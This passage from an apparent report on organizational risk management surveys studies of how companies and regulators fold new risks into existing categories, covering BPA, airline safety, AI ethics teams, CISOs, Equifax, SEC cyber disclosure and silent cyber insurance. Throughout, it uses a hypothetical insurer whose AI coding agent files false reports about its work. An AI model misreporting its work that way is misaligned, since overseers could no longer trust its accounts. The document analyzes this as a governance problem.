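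In two studies, people cooperated less under the weak sanction than under no sanction at all. The second study suggested that the sanction made them more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. City Ethics' *Institutional Corruption Conference IV* reports Tenbrunsel's explanation in a talk that people weigh costs and benefits when they think they are making a business decision, but consider fairness and harm when they think it is an ethical one. When people weigh costs and benefits, the gains from not cooperating can easily outweigh a small fine.

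Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson found a similar effect in an economic game in which players could contribute to a common good. When players committed publicly and in advance to a weak punishment, they cooperated less than players did with no punishment. But the researchers found little sign that people contributed less out of spite, and they don't think the loss of positive feelings fully explains the result. They note that in the experiments where punishment increases cooperation, players usually decide on it after seeing what others have done. The backfire effect therefore seems real but limited to certain kinds of punishment, and its cause is uncertain.

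A label can also change decisions when the rules are practically the same. Kim and Hirsch (2022) had people negotiate a pollution policy described as either a tax or a cap-and-trade program, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. The two can be equivalent in economic theory. The negotiators agreed on more protective policies when the policy was called a tax, even though environmentalists tend to prefer cap-and-trade for its firm limit on emissions. Negotiation resembles what happens in a company more than a solitary questionnaire does, so the result is useful evidence that discussion does not simply cancel out the effect of a label.

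These experiments support part of the second prediction. If the legal department describes false reports by agents as a contractual matter with a modest penalty, engineers may start weighing the penalty against the cost of avoiding it, and think less about the customers who could be harmed. The experiments do not show that a compliance label always has this effect. A large penalty, or a manager who keeps mentioning the customers, might prevent it.

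### Threats, losses and professional background

Dutton and Jackson theorized that labels influence action, but their experiment tested an earlier step, which is how managers choose a label. In the first study in *Discerning Threats and Opportunities*, they identified the characteristics that managers associate with each label. In the second, they varied an issue's characteristics and observed whether managers saw it as a threat or an opportunity. The managers were more sensitive to signs of threat, which suggests that they might notice a dangerous new risk before it causes a large loss. That would count slightly against the fourth prediction, but managers can notice a threat much more easily than they can obtain the staff and money to deal with it.

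*Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* tested whether organizations act differently in response to the two, and found the expected effects only for threats. Calling an AI risk a threat may therefore affect a company's actions more than calling AI an opportunity, although the study does not show which department would take charge.

The first prediction has the least experimental support. In a small study from 1958, DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon asked 23 executives to read a long case about a steel company and name the company's most important problem. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. This suggests that specialists notice what their own department handles, but James Walsh found much less of a pattern in a later study. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues systematically repeated both studies to investigate why their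 conclusions differed (*The selective perception of managers revisited*, 1997). Even a strong effect would show only what managers notice, not who is assigned a risk when security, legal and engineering each see it as their own, or when none of them wants it.

People's behavior after disasters is more informative about the fourth prediction than any of the experiments. Slovic and colleagues cite evidence that purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then fall steadily as memories fade. They also quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains used recent floods to judge the worst they needed to worry about. If companies behave similarly, a serious AI incident could lead them to create a standalone category, but they might design it for a repeat of that incident and gradually stop funding it if nothing else happened.

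## Field studies of organizations facing unfamiliar risks

Researchers have also read documents, interviewed staff and sometimes watched them work to learn how organizations handle new risks. The most detailed study of risk translation is about a chemical in baby bottles.

### Seven versions of one chemical

Bisphenol A (BPA) is a synthetic chemical that manufacturers use in hard plastic bottles and the linings of food cans. In 1993 scientists listed it among chemicals that might interfere with the hormones of people and animals, an unfamiliar kind of harm at the time. Scientists were still arguing twenty years later about whether low doses were dangerous.

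Hardy and Maguire (2020), in *Organizations, risk translation, and the ecology of risks*, traced how organizations in Canada and Australia dealt with BPA from 1993 to 2013. They collected scientific articles, news reports and the organizations' own documents. In 2011 and 2012 they also interviewed 58 scientists, regulators, manufacturers, retailers and campaigners.

Nobody could say with confidence how likely BPA was to cause harm, so each group treated BPA as a kind of risk it already knew how to manage. Each group saw itself as the one under threat, often from something other than the chemical.

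| Group | Risk it managed | What it felt threatened by | What it did | Effect on BPA's standing as a risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endocrinologists (hormone scientists) | Professional | Toxicologists with outdated methods | Developed tests for the effects of low doses | Strengthened |
| Toxicologists | Professional | Endocrinologists with unproven methods | Ran standard tests and found no harm | Weakened |
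| Manufacturers | Regulatory | New government restrictions | Funded research and publicized findings of safety | Weakened |
| Retailers | Reputational | Products that worried customers | Withdrew them and sold "BPA-free" ones | Strengthened |
| Campaign groups | Reputational | Losing supporters by failing to act | Lobbied, demonstrated and published their own tests | Strengthened |
| Canadian regulators | Operational | Procedures that could not cope with such chemicals | Changed the procedures and gave BPA priority | Strengthened |
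| Australian regulators | Operational | Pressure to abandon sound procedures | Kept the procedures | Weakened |

Canadian and Australian regulators both faced an operational risk, but they responded in opposite ways. Canadian regulators thought their usual process was too slow and might miss harm from hormone-disrupting chemicals. In 2006 they introduced a faster program, and they began having the staff who assess risks work alongside the staff who decide what to do about them. Australian regulators were more worried that frightened journalists and politicians would push them away from scientific evidence, so they kept these two jobs strictly separate. It is therefore hard to predict how an organization will respond to an "operational risk" without knowing which operation is in danger.

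### How separate translations established a new risk

In Hardy and Maguire's analysis, a group weakened the case against BPA when it treated BPA like any other chemical, for example by relying on standard tests, established experts or other countries' rulings. It strengthened the case when it disputed those methods or singled BPA out, whether through a special assessment or a "BPA-free" label. A group could single BPA out without believing it was dangerous.

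One group's precautions could also make another group's problem worse. In the 1990s, each new study of low doses made toxicologists more anxious about scientific standards and manufacturers more anxious about regulation. Both groups responded with more standard tests and more assurances of safety, which endocrinologists saw as an attack on good science. For about a decade, the two sides' efforts roughly offset each other.

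The balance began to change around 2005, when Canadian regulators and campaigners became involved. Supporters expected the campaigners to use the regulators' special review, and the campaigners' publicity put more pressure on the regulators. Together they made BPA products awkward to sell. Australian campaigners then had to match the Canadians' success, and some of the Canadians went to Australia to help. Australian retailers came under the same pressure a little later.

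By 2013 the European Union, the United States, China and several other countries had banned BPA from baby bottles. The OECD had published a guide to identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals, and methods that toxicologists had once dismissed were slowly gaining acceptance. In Canada, the combined actions of campaigners, retailers and regulators established BPA as a risk, but each group was managing its own problem, and Hardy and Maguire found no sign that they had formed a coalition.

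### Retailers who acted without deciding

The retailers are the best evidence that assigning a new risk to an existing category does not always suppress it. In December 2007 Mountain Equipment Co-op, a Canadian cooperative, stopped selling hard plastic water bottles and food containers because its members were worried about bisphenol A (BPA). It told customers, "These products are not defective and have not been recalled." The Canadian government published its draft finding that BPA was toxic four months later.

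Larger Canadian chains soon did the same. In 2010 several Australian retailers agreed to phase out baby bottles containing BPA, although two government agencies had concluded that the chemical posed no risk. One Canadian retailer told Hardy and Maguire that customers had returned about 18,000 products, and that withdrawing them had earned the company a lot of loyalty even though nobody was sure BPA was harmful.

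These companies never worked out whether BPA was dangerous, and they judged success by whether customers were happy. They still removed products containing it from their shelves, and the first company did so before the regulator had reached a conclusion. If they had created a separate category for hormone-disrupting chemicals, with its own scientists, those scientists might have taken years to recommend removing the products.

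But the retailers could sell a different bottle, their customers could easily tell which bottles to avoid, and campaigners kept the subject in the news. None of this is true of a harmless false report by an AI agent, so a company that treated such reports purely as a reputational risk would probably ignore them until one became public. A company can also protect its reputation by removing whatever customers have heard of, in this case BPA, even if the replacement is no safer.

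The same process can also make something seem less risky. Hardy and Maguire use other researchers' work to compare BPA with genetically modified crops in the United States. The Department of Agriculture had trouble justifying its approvals scientifically, so it relied on favorable assessments from the Food and Drug Administration, which was under pressure to get the crops to market. Seed companies feared regulation and lobbied against it. Some food companies, including Heinz, removed modified ingredients to protect their reputations, but the crops spread.

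Neither story shows whether the organizations were right. Hardy and Maguire study how people came to treat BPA as a risk and do not try to settle how much harm it does. Readers can therefore see the retailers' response as a success for folding or as an expensive false alarm, depending on whether they think BPA is dangerous.

Hardy and Maguire also claim, more ambitiously, that an organization's interests result from the translation it makes. In their view, manufacturers opposed restrictions because they saw BPA as a regulatory risk. If they had seen it as a strategic risk, they might have developed substitutes and even argued that BPA was dangerous. The claim is plausible for the regulators, who had similar jobs and reached opposite positions. It is less convincing for the manufacturers, since a company that makes a lot of BPA has an obvious reason to oppose a ban.

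Another possible explanation for Canada's decision is the process it used to assess BPA. Kiss (2015), in *Where Did All The Baby Bottles Go?*, points out that this process was more formal, systematic and pluralistic than Canada's earlier regulation of hazardous substances. If the process made the difference, how an organization examines a risk may matter more than the category it uses.

An earlier study by the same two researchers, *Organizing Processes and the Construction of Risk* (Maguire and Hardy, 2013), supports this to some extent. It compares how Canadian authorities handled BPA and a chemical whose risks were already familiar. It contrasts normalizing with "problematizing", in which, roughly, officials ask whether their existing knowledge still holds for a chemical. The study suggests that the same authorities can do both, so an existing department doesn't have to treat every new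 risk as an old one.

The BPA research compares whole organizations, which is its main weakness for understanding companies. It shows that retailers treated BPA as a threat to their reputations, but not whether the legal, marketing or product safety department made that decision. It therefore supports the prediction that companies narrow a risk to the harm it could do to them, but offers almost no evidence about which department receives the risk. The evidence on retailers' motives is also limited, because only three of the 58 interviews were with retailers.

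### Airline investigators and small doubts

BPA attracted attention because campaigners and customers complained about it. Airlines have to find risks that nobody outside the company has noticed, which they do mostly by studying minor incidents. Staff must report anything that might affect flight safety, such as a misheard instruction or a wrong entry in a technical log. The reports go to a safety unit independent of the people running the flights. In a large airline, four or five investigators may receive about 9,000 reports a year, nearly all about problems that someone corrected before they caused harm.

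Macrae (2007), in *Interrogating the Unknown*, studied how investigators at a large British airline and six other organizations decide which reports matter. He spent about 400 hours observing the airline and sat with its investigators as they assessed 464 reports. He also interviewed investigators at all seven organizations.

The investigators assumed they never knew enough. When few reports arrived, they suspected staff were not reporting problems. If a serious problem surprised them, they considered it their own failure. Macrae calls this attitude interpretive vigilance and describes four ways they turned an ordinary report into a reason for doubt.

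Investigators connected new incidents with past accidents. When a crew used nearly the whole runway after a problem with the windscreen wipers distracted them, an investigator immediately thought of another airline's aircraft that had run off a runway in heavy rain. Investigators also looked for patterns. One linked four superficially different mistakes, including a slight roll past a stop line and a forgotten altimeter setting, because in each case the crew seemed to have been distracted.

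Investigators also looked for things that did not fit. In one case, engineers had responded to an engine warning by telling the crew to run the engine twice on the ground and then depart. This was a typical sequence, but an investigator felt there should have been more checks, and after some phone calls found that the engine specialists were unhappy too. Finally, investigators looked for new events. Some flight controls had briefly stuck at high altitude because dried de-icing fluid had absorbed moisture on humid days and then frozen. Other airlines had the same problem.

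The first two methods depend on familiar categories, so the investigators, like companies, were treating new events as old ones. But comparing a long landing to a famous accident made the landing seem more serious, and the investigators started an inquiry. When a company calls an agent's false report a software defect, staff usually use the label to decide when they can close the case.

Companies with AI agents could also divide work the way the airline did. Its investigators asked specialists elsewhere in the airline for information and opinions, but they continued to oversee each case and could compare it with others. The insurer in the earlier example could have engineering or security handle each false report while a small separate team kept a single list of them all.

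Macrae's study describes how the investigators work, but it did not measure how many risks they found or missed. Their methods probably produce a lot of false alarms, because they were willing to call two similar events a trend. They could also compare new reports with decades of past accidents, while a company that has just started using AI agents has very few to draw on.

Ordinary companies may also begin with an open-ended search for risks. *Risk Management Unveiling and Taming Danger* (Grassin-Drake, 2016) draws on interviews with 34 senior executives, board members and risk managers, most of them at one bank and one manufacturer. Many said they identified risks by questioning habits and trying to see the business from several angles. They then gave each risk a category, a score and an owner. If this is typical, companies that fold a new risk into an existing category tend to lose information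 about it during assessment, after somebody has already noticed what is unusual.

A company can also miss a risk before it tries to categorize it. In one interview, the head of a pharmaceutical company recalled that viruses had affected two competitors, but that a virus "was not a part of our vocabulary" until one closed the company's own plant. Grassin-Drake found many of the interviewees through personal and professional connections and does not claim that their practices are typical. Risk managers also have a reason to describe themselves as creative thinkers.

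### Ethics staff at technology companies

In the late 2010s, technology companies began hiring people to be responsible for the ethics of their products, including AI. Two interview studies describe this work. The studies are now mostly of historical interest because the staff worked on issues such as fairness in automated decisions, not on frontier risk or agents that misreport their work. But these companies also had to decide where to put an unfamiliar problem.

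Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees for *Owning Ethics* (2019). Most of the interviewees had some formal responsibility for ethics, and nearly all said that public criticism was a main reason their jobs existed. Public criticism is a milder trigger than the large loss or legal duty in the fourth prediction, though it often followed a scandal such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data.

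Interviewees had trouble saying which part of the company ethics belonged to, since legal, policy, safety, research, content moderation and product design all seemed related to it. They often looked for a gap between existing departments, so those departments largely determined what was left for ethics to cover. A common approach was to have senior leaders assess ethical problems as legal, financial or reputational risks. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot.

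Metcalf and colleagues worry that this approach leads people to accept harm as long as the cost to the company is tolerable. They compare it with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster, in which NASA staff followed their risk procedures responsibly yet gradually came to accept signs of danger as normal. NASA had clear limits, such as loss of life, but technology companies had no formal equivalent. Companies also copied one another's responses to public scandals and rarely discussed products they had decided not to launch, so they learned little from cases that had gone well.

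For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them with people involved in ethics or responsible AI. They found that ethics staff often assigned new AI risks to existing categories themselves. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product, because everyone could support that.

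This got the teams to listen, but product quality is a poor category for some problems. Several interviewees gave examples where the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature, which is hard to present as an improvement to the AI. Similarly, a company may find it easy to treat an agent's false reports as a quality problem and fix them, but harder to ask whether the agent should be doing the job at all.

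Metrics caused more difficulty than vocabulary. Managers judged teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users. One former intern was assigned to find evidence that a harmful feature would cost more money than restricting it, but never saw anyone find evidence that strong. When ethics staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, some engineers asked what score they needed to reach, and there was often no good answer. These findings support the second prediction quite well, since even people whose job was to protect outsiders had to show harm to the company.

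Having a separate team did not solve the problem. Companies reorganized so often that staff lost the personal relationships they relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Most staff had no power to stop a launch. One interviewee started a company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to discover problems just before a launch and would have had no protection if he objected. A risk can have an owner and still go largely unmanaged if the owner has to persuade everyone else to act.

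But Ali and colleagues do not think the work was purely for show. Ethics staff sometimes succeeded, especially when product teams consulted them early and took an interest. Results depended heavily on personalities, so the same problem might lead to changes in one product and go unaddressed in another.

### Did privacy officers gain real influence?

Privacy is an older category than AI ethics and has its own laws, staff and executives. Its history should therefore show what happens to a standalone category once it is established, but the two main accounts seem to contradict each other.

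For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom peers had identified as leaders in the field. They describe a shift in focus from procedures towards the substance of protecting people's privacy. They argue that the critics of American privacy law were mostly right about its text but had ignored what companies were doing in practice.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman is much more pessimistic. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) argues that companies and others confuse training, audits and paper trails with actual protection. The argument borrows Edelman's idea of legal endogeneity and closely matches the fifth prediction. The paper draws on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance products. Waldman does not think privacy staff are insincere, but told TeachPrivacy that they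 work within corporate structures that co-opt them.

Bamberger and Mulligan disagree with Waldman partly because they asked different people. Bamberger and Mulligan concentrated on privacy officers, while Waldman turned to the technologists who build products, as *digging deeper into privacy on the ground*, from the professional association IAPP, explains. Waldman (2017), in *Designing Without Privacy*, accepts that powerful privacy officers were pushing their companies to take privacy seriously, but argues that these officers cannot change everyday design work by themselves. Both accounts could therefore be true of the same company, where an executive might have real influence over policy while engineers three levels below work much as before.

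The type of law may matter too. In their later book *Privacy on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan compared five countries and found that companies in the more rule-bound ones, such as France and Spain, tended to rely on compliance processes instead of making privacy part of their ordinary practices. This complicates the fifth prediction, that vague rules lead to symbolic compliance, because precise rules can also encourage it by specifying exactly which documents a company must produce.

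Waldman's critics also reasonably question the evidence. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), the privacy lawyer Al Gidari said it was wrong to conclude that privacy assessments were not working. A company may complete an assessment mechanically and still occasionally find a serious problem. Interviews alone cannot show whether assessments work. Researchers would need to compare similar products with and without them.

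### What interviews cannot show

Interviews are good for learning how people understand their work, and can reveal things that no company would put in an annual report. They are much worse for learning how common a practice is. Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately chose leading privacy officers, so their findings may describe the best companies. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Their sample may be missing the companies with the most to hide, as well as people who were content and saw no reason to talk. Interview studies of CISOs and climate-risk managers have similar problems.

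People also misremember, and they tend to give tidy reasons for decisions that were confused at the time. Hardy and Maguire reduced this problem by checking interviews against documents from the period. Documents cannot fully solve it, because a retailer might publish the same statement whether it withdrew a product out of concern for babies or only to protect its sales.

The greatest difficulty in studying folding is that people cannot describe what they never noticed. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director who had never needed to consult the company's fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely surfaced there. Outside researchers had repeatedly criticized the company's algorithms for racial bias, but an interviewer who spoke only to the director would have recorded a well-managed company.

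Researchers would do better to start with the incidents. They could sample AI agents' false reports from a company's activity logs, including the harmless ones, and trace who received each one, what they called it and whether anyone connected it with the others. Macrae came closest to this by sitting beside investigators as incident reports arrived, but he saw only the incidents that somebody had chosen to report.

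## How cyber risk became a separate category

Companies have already worked out for cyber risk much of what they are now working out for AI. Cyber risk began as a technical matter for IT staff. It now has its own executive, disclosure rules and insurance market, which developed separately over about thirty years. Large companies had security chiefs long before US regulators required them to describe their security to investors, and in the late 2010s many insurers were still exposed to cyber losses they had never meant to cover.

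### A bank hires the first CISO

In June 1994 the American bank Citicorp discovered that hackers had broken into the system that its corporate customers used to move money between accounts. SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*, a profile of the security executive Steve Katz, puts the illegal transfers at about $11 million and the final loss at $400,000. Citicorp kept the attack quiet until the FBI sought the extradition of its main suspect from the UK. With the story about to come out, the board told the chief executive to hire someone to prevent another attack.

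Steve Katz became a chief information security officer (CISO) in 1995 and is widely considered the world's first. In an interview quoted in ISC2's *First CISO Steve Katz Passes Away* (2023), he recalled that nobody had used the title before.

A loss of $400,000 was tiny for a bank of that size, so the board was probably more worried about publicity. Katz's first task was to visit Citicorp's 20 biggest customers and explain what had happened and what the bank was doing about it. None of them left. He then built a security team of about 600 full-time and part-time staff. So the first CISO started by managing a reputational risk, much like the retailers that withdrew BPA bottles, but he also received the staff to work on the underlying problem.

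This only loosely fits the prediction that standalone categories follow a large loss or a legal duty. Katz had been running a security department at another bank, Morgan Guaranty, since 1984, and the profile mentions no disaster that led to it. The attack on Citicorp may have mainly affected how senior the job was.

Katz was good at explaining security in terms his listeners understood. At Morgan Guaranty, a demonstration of early antivirus software found infected computers, and he spoke to the board the next day. He asked the directors to imagine a trader watching the sixes and sevens on a screen turn into nines, rather than explaining viruses to them. They asked what a fix would cost, and he got the $400,000 he requested.

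The board approved the money to prevent bad trades, but Katz spent it on software that removed viruses. Describing the risk in familiar terms did little harm because Katz, who understood the original problem, was still in charge of solving it. If the board had given the problem to the head of trading, that person might have asked traders to double-check their screens.

### Where the CISO belongs

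When companies began appointing chief information security officers (CISOs), the obvious boss for them was the chief information officer (CIO), the head of IT. ISACA's *From Humble Beginnings* dates the CIO role to the early 1980s, about a decade before the first CISO. According to SecurityWeek, CISOs still most commonly report to the CIO.

Katz thought it was a mistake for the CISO to report to the CIO, and would have preferred the chief risk officer or the chief executive. A CIO is supposed to introduce new systems that make the business work better, and these often make it less secure. If the CIO and CISO disagree, the CIO can fire the CISO. SecurityWeek retells a possibly apocryphal story in which a CIO threatened to fire Katz for opposing a new system. Katz replied that he would speak to the board first, and that the CIO would then have to explain why he had refused the advice.

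The first CISO called cybersecurity a tool for managing business risk and wanted to rename the job "Chief Information Risk Officer". He believed that a businessperson with a good understanding of technology and a team of specialists could do it. He supported having a separate executive with direct access to the board, but he wanted that executive to judge success by the effect on the business.

This is reasonable when customers and the company lose from the same event, as Citicorp's customers would have if thieves had emptied their accounts, but it is less helpful when the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the company. Katz's case for independence also rests on his own experience, and the profile has no figures on whether companies whose CISOs report elsewhere suffer fewer attacks. A clear advantage of reporting to the CIO is that the CISO works closely with the people who have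 to install the security fixes.

### Equifax separates security from IT

The American credit-reporting company Equifax had a separate security chief, but a 2017 breach still exposed the personal information of 148 million Americans. The Republican majority on the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee published a report on the breach in December 2018. Crowell & Moring's *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach* (2018) summarizes its findings.

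Equifax's chief security officer (CSO) reported to the chief legal officer, which was unusual. Security staff wrote the security policies, but IT staff had to carry them out, and the CSO had no direct authority over IT staff. The committee called the result an "accountability gap".

The attackers got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, open-source software used in one of Equifax's public-facing systems. Once a flaw like this becomes public, a company has to find every system that uses the software and patch it. Equifax ran two commercial scanning tools that had been updated to look for the flaw, and both failed to find it.

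A complete inventory of systems might have helped, but Equifax didn't have one and had turned down several internal requests to fund one. It also had not clearly assigned anyone to keep each system up to date, and relied instead on employees to name themselves as the owners of particular systems. The committee described the patching policy as operating "on the honor system".

Other safeguards failed after the attackers got in. The first system they entered could reach more than 40 internal databases but needed only three. The tool that should have detected the intrusion had not worked for 19 months because a security certificate had expired. Staff discovered the attack as soon as they renewed the certificate.

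Equifax formally had most of what a standalone cyber risk category requires, including a senior executive, a specialist staff and written policies. But often no one was clearly responsible for patching a given system. Like the ethics staff at technology companies, the CSO had to rely on other people to act. The reporting line probably made this worse, since a dispute about a patch would have had to go up through the legal department and then across to IT.

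It is harder to say how much the reporting line contributed to the breach. The committee also blamed Equifax's rapid growth, which had left it with many old, custom-built systems that it could not properly secure. A CSO who reported to the CIO would have had the same systems and might also have failed to get money for an inventory. A single breach also does not show how many companies have a similar structure and have not been breached.

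The House Oversight Committee had good access to evidence. According to its *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), investigators reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents, met with numerous current and former employees, and held transcribed interviews with three former employees who had worked directly with IT. But the investigators already knew the breach had happened, and such knowledge tends to make every earlier weakness look decisive.

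Katz's complaint about CIOs is compatible with the failure at Equifax, because a CISO needs both enough independence to object to what IT is doing and enough authority to make IT change it. Equifax's arrangement gave its CISO some independence but little authority. If the insurer in the earlier example appointed a head of AI behavior, that person could require engineers to compare agents' reports with their activity logs, but the rule would achieve little if engineers could ignore it whenever an update was late.

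### Relying on one interpreter

Giving a risk to a specialist also means other executives have to trust someone whose work they can't easily judge. *Cyber security is a dark art* (Da Silva and Jensen, 2022) draws on interviews with 15 CISOs and six senior leaders at 18 companies, conducted between October 2019 and July 2020. All the companies were listed on a major stock market, and most were UK-based multinationals. The senior leaders were two chief executives, two finance chiefs, a CIO and a non-executive director.

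Da Silva and Jensen compare the CISO to a soothsayer because most executives find cybersecurity mysterious and frightening and depend on the CISO to interpret it for them. This knowledge gives CISOs some status but also makes them outsiders, and companies often use them as scapegoats when something goes wrong.

The researchers also found that CISOs sometimes behave in self-serving ways, which the researchers call "cyber sophistry". They connect this behavior to job insecurity and to the CISO's identity as the person who protects everyone else from a threat. Because a protector has little value without a threat, CISOs have a reason to keep their colleagues worried.

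Assigning an unfamiliar risk to an existing category can make it look too ordinary, as Hardy and Maguire argue, but a specialist owner may make it look worse than it is. A board would have difficulty detecting either error. The problem would be worse if the board gave AI risk to a new executive. Companies have much less experience with AI incidents than with cyber incidents, so the board would have less to compare the executive's warnings with.

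One of the two researchers, a working CISO, conducted every interview, and they found participants through their professional contacts. CISOs may have spoken more openly to a fellow CISO, but he may also have shared assumptions that an outsider would have questioned. The researchers wanted to interview a senior leader at each company but could get only six.

Companies have since given CISOs even more to do. *Beyond the Firewall*, a 2026 University of Cambridge report by Learmount, draws on interviews with 23 people, including CISOs, board directors and regulators. They describe the CISO's role changing from technical manager to strategic adviser, who must explain threats in business terms and help shape the company's direction. The report also discusses suppliers' security, remote work and growing legal liability, and lists "role fatigue" among the profession's problems.

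Losses from cyberattacks help explain why boards expect so much. Learmount reports that a ransomware attack cost the British retailer Marks & Spencer an estimated £300 million in profit. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for five weeks, disrupted 5,000 businesses in its supply chain, and cost an estimated total of nearly £1.9 billion.

Boards still have trouble interpreting cyber risk, even with more contact with CISOs. In a global survey Learmount cites, 82% of CISOs said they dealt directly with the chief executive. The survey also found that 44% of CISOs thought they kept the board adequately informed about security progress, but only 29% of board members agreed. Learmount's interviewees say boards tend to focus on compliance and financial risk and often lack basic knowledge of cybersecurity.

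Part of Learmount's remedy is to make cyber risk less separate. He thinks departments should share responsibility for it and managers should include it in everyday business decisions. This advice is hardly self-serving, although the foreword is by the chief executive of ISTARI, a cybersecurity company with an interest in persuading boards to spend more. But sharing responsibility could repeat what happened at Equifax, where it was spread so widely that nobody clearly had it.

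Giving the CISO every new AI risk could also overload them. A CISO already dealing with ransomware and hundreds of suppliers will probably put off investigating a false report that has not harmed anyone.

### New York requires an officer

Since 2017, New York's financial regulator has required the companies it covers to appoint a chief information security officer (CISO). The *Cybersecurity governance* rule in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations requires the CISO to report in writing to the company's senior governing body at least once a year. The CISO can work for the company, an affiliate or an outside service provider, so a small firm can use a contractor.

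A regulator can easily check an appointment and an annual report, but a company could in theory meet both requirements without becoming any safer. New York has gradually added requirements for the security work itself. According to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Final Cybersecurity Rules* (2025), the last two provisions of the state's latest amendments took effect on November 1, 2025. One covers multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and the other requires policies and procedures for keeping an inventory of systems. Companies first had to certify compliance with both in reports due by April 15, 2026.

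Equifax had a security chief but no complete inventory, so the later inventory requirement addresses a weakness that requiring a CISO would not have fixed. A company could still write a good inventory policy and keep a poor inventory, but an examiner can check by picking a few systems and seeing whether they are listed. It is harder to test whether a company has met a duty to manage cyber risk well.

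### Telling investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took longer to treat cyber risk separately. In 2018 it issued guidance that companies should disclose important cyber risks under the existing headings of their filings, such as risk factors and legal proceedings. In 2023 it adopted rules specifically for cybersecurity.

One rule, Item 106, requires public companies to describe each year how they assess and manage material cyber risks, meaning risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. They must also describe how their board and management oversee these risks. The other, Item 1.05, requires companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

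Both rules soon drew criticism. LexBlog reports that five banking and finance associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind the incident rule. By December, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, had expressed doubts about whether that rule was useful or necessary, according to Covington's *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025). Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* notes that Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying Item 106. Both rules were still in effect in April 2026, when the same five associations asked the SEC to rescind them.

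SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) is a good statement of the case against standalone categories. In it, the associations argue that Item 106 gives one kind of risk more prominence than others that may matter more to a particular company. They also argue that cyber risk makes other risks worse, so describing it separately can hide how it affects the rest of the business. They add that detailed disclosures could help attackers, for example by naming the role of an officer whom a criminal could impersonate.

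They also say that companies' disclosures have become very similar, and that some companies may be setting up internal processes to suit Item 106 and copying their competitors' descriptions. This resembles what Edelman found in employment law and supports the prediction that policies and offices come to count as proof of compliance. But competent companies would also describe many of the same precautions, so similar wording is only weak evidence that the precautions are for show.

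The associations represent companies that have to pay for compliance, and they might have objected to any rule of this kind. If the SEC withdrew its rules, as they propose, banks would still have CISOs and report to their supervisors in confidence. Cyber risk can therefore remain a separate category inside a company even if it stops being one in the annual report.

The dispute over definitions is more relevant to AI. Item 106 defines a cybersecurity incident as "an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related unauthorized occurrences", that jeopardizes a company's information or systems. In the insurance example, the coding agent had permission to read the files and write its report, so the false report alone almost certainly would not count as an incident. The leak could count, because the strangers who read customers' claims probably did not have permission.

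SIFMA and the other associations want the SEC to delete the words about a series. They say it is unclear whether a series means repeated attacks by one person, similar attacks by different people, or incidents with something in common over a long period. Their objection is reasonable, because a company can't count related events without knowing what makes them related. But deleting the phrase would remove an instruction to consider small events together, which is how a company would notice that twelve minor false reports were part of the same problem.

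There is no equivalent rule for AI. In December 2025, Atkins declined to require specific disclosures about AI risks because he thought the general rules already covered anything material. US companies therefore disclose AI risks roughly as they disclosed cyber risks after the 2018 guidance.

### Silent cyber

Insurers had a different reason to separate cyber risk. They did not know how much of it they had taken on. Suppose malicious software makes a furnace overheat, the factory burns down, and the owner's fire policy doesn't mention cyberattacks. The owner would expect the insurer to pay, but the insurer may never have considered this cause of fire when it set the price.

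People in the industry call this "silent" cyber risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2017), which supervises British insurers, defined it as the risk from policies that do not explicitly include or exclude cyber cover. Affirmative cyber risk comes from policies that explicitly cover cyber losses. The regulator's definition of a cyber loss includes accidents as well as attacks, and damage to physical property as well as to data.

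Silent cyber shows how folding a new risk into existing categories can hide its total size. An insurer's property, cargo and factory underwriters might each think a cyber loss too unlikely to matter. But one failure at a large cloud provider could lead to claims on all of their policies in the same week, and nobody at the company would have added up the potential losses.

The regulator told insurers to assess this exposure and reduce any unintended part of it. They could charge more and offer explicit cover, exclude cyber losses, or limit what they would pay. It also expected each board to own a strategy for cyber risk, review the silent exposure at least once a year, and receive figures for the total. Insurers had to test how they would cope with severe losses that they would expect only once in 200 years.

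These instructions followed the regulator's review of the industry between October 2015 and June 2016. The case is a modest exception to the idea that a risk becomes a separate category only after a disaster, because the regulator went looking for a problem that insurers' own records did not show.

Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many groups of underwriters sell insurance, turned the expectation into a requirement. Dunn (2019) told the market in *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* that every policy would have to state whether it covered cyber losses. From January 1, 2020, the requirement applied to insurance against damage to a customer's own property. Liability insurance and treaty reinsurance, in which one insurer covers a whole portfolio of another's policies, would follow in two phases during 2020 and 2021.

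Dunn lists 19 classes of business in the first phase, including cargo, fine art, yachts and livestock. Where local law prevented underwriters from changing a policy's wording, Lloyd's told them to count the policy as covering cyber losses when they calculated their exposure.

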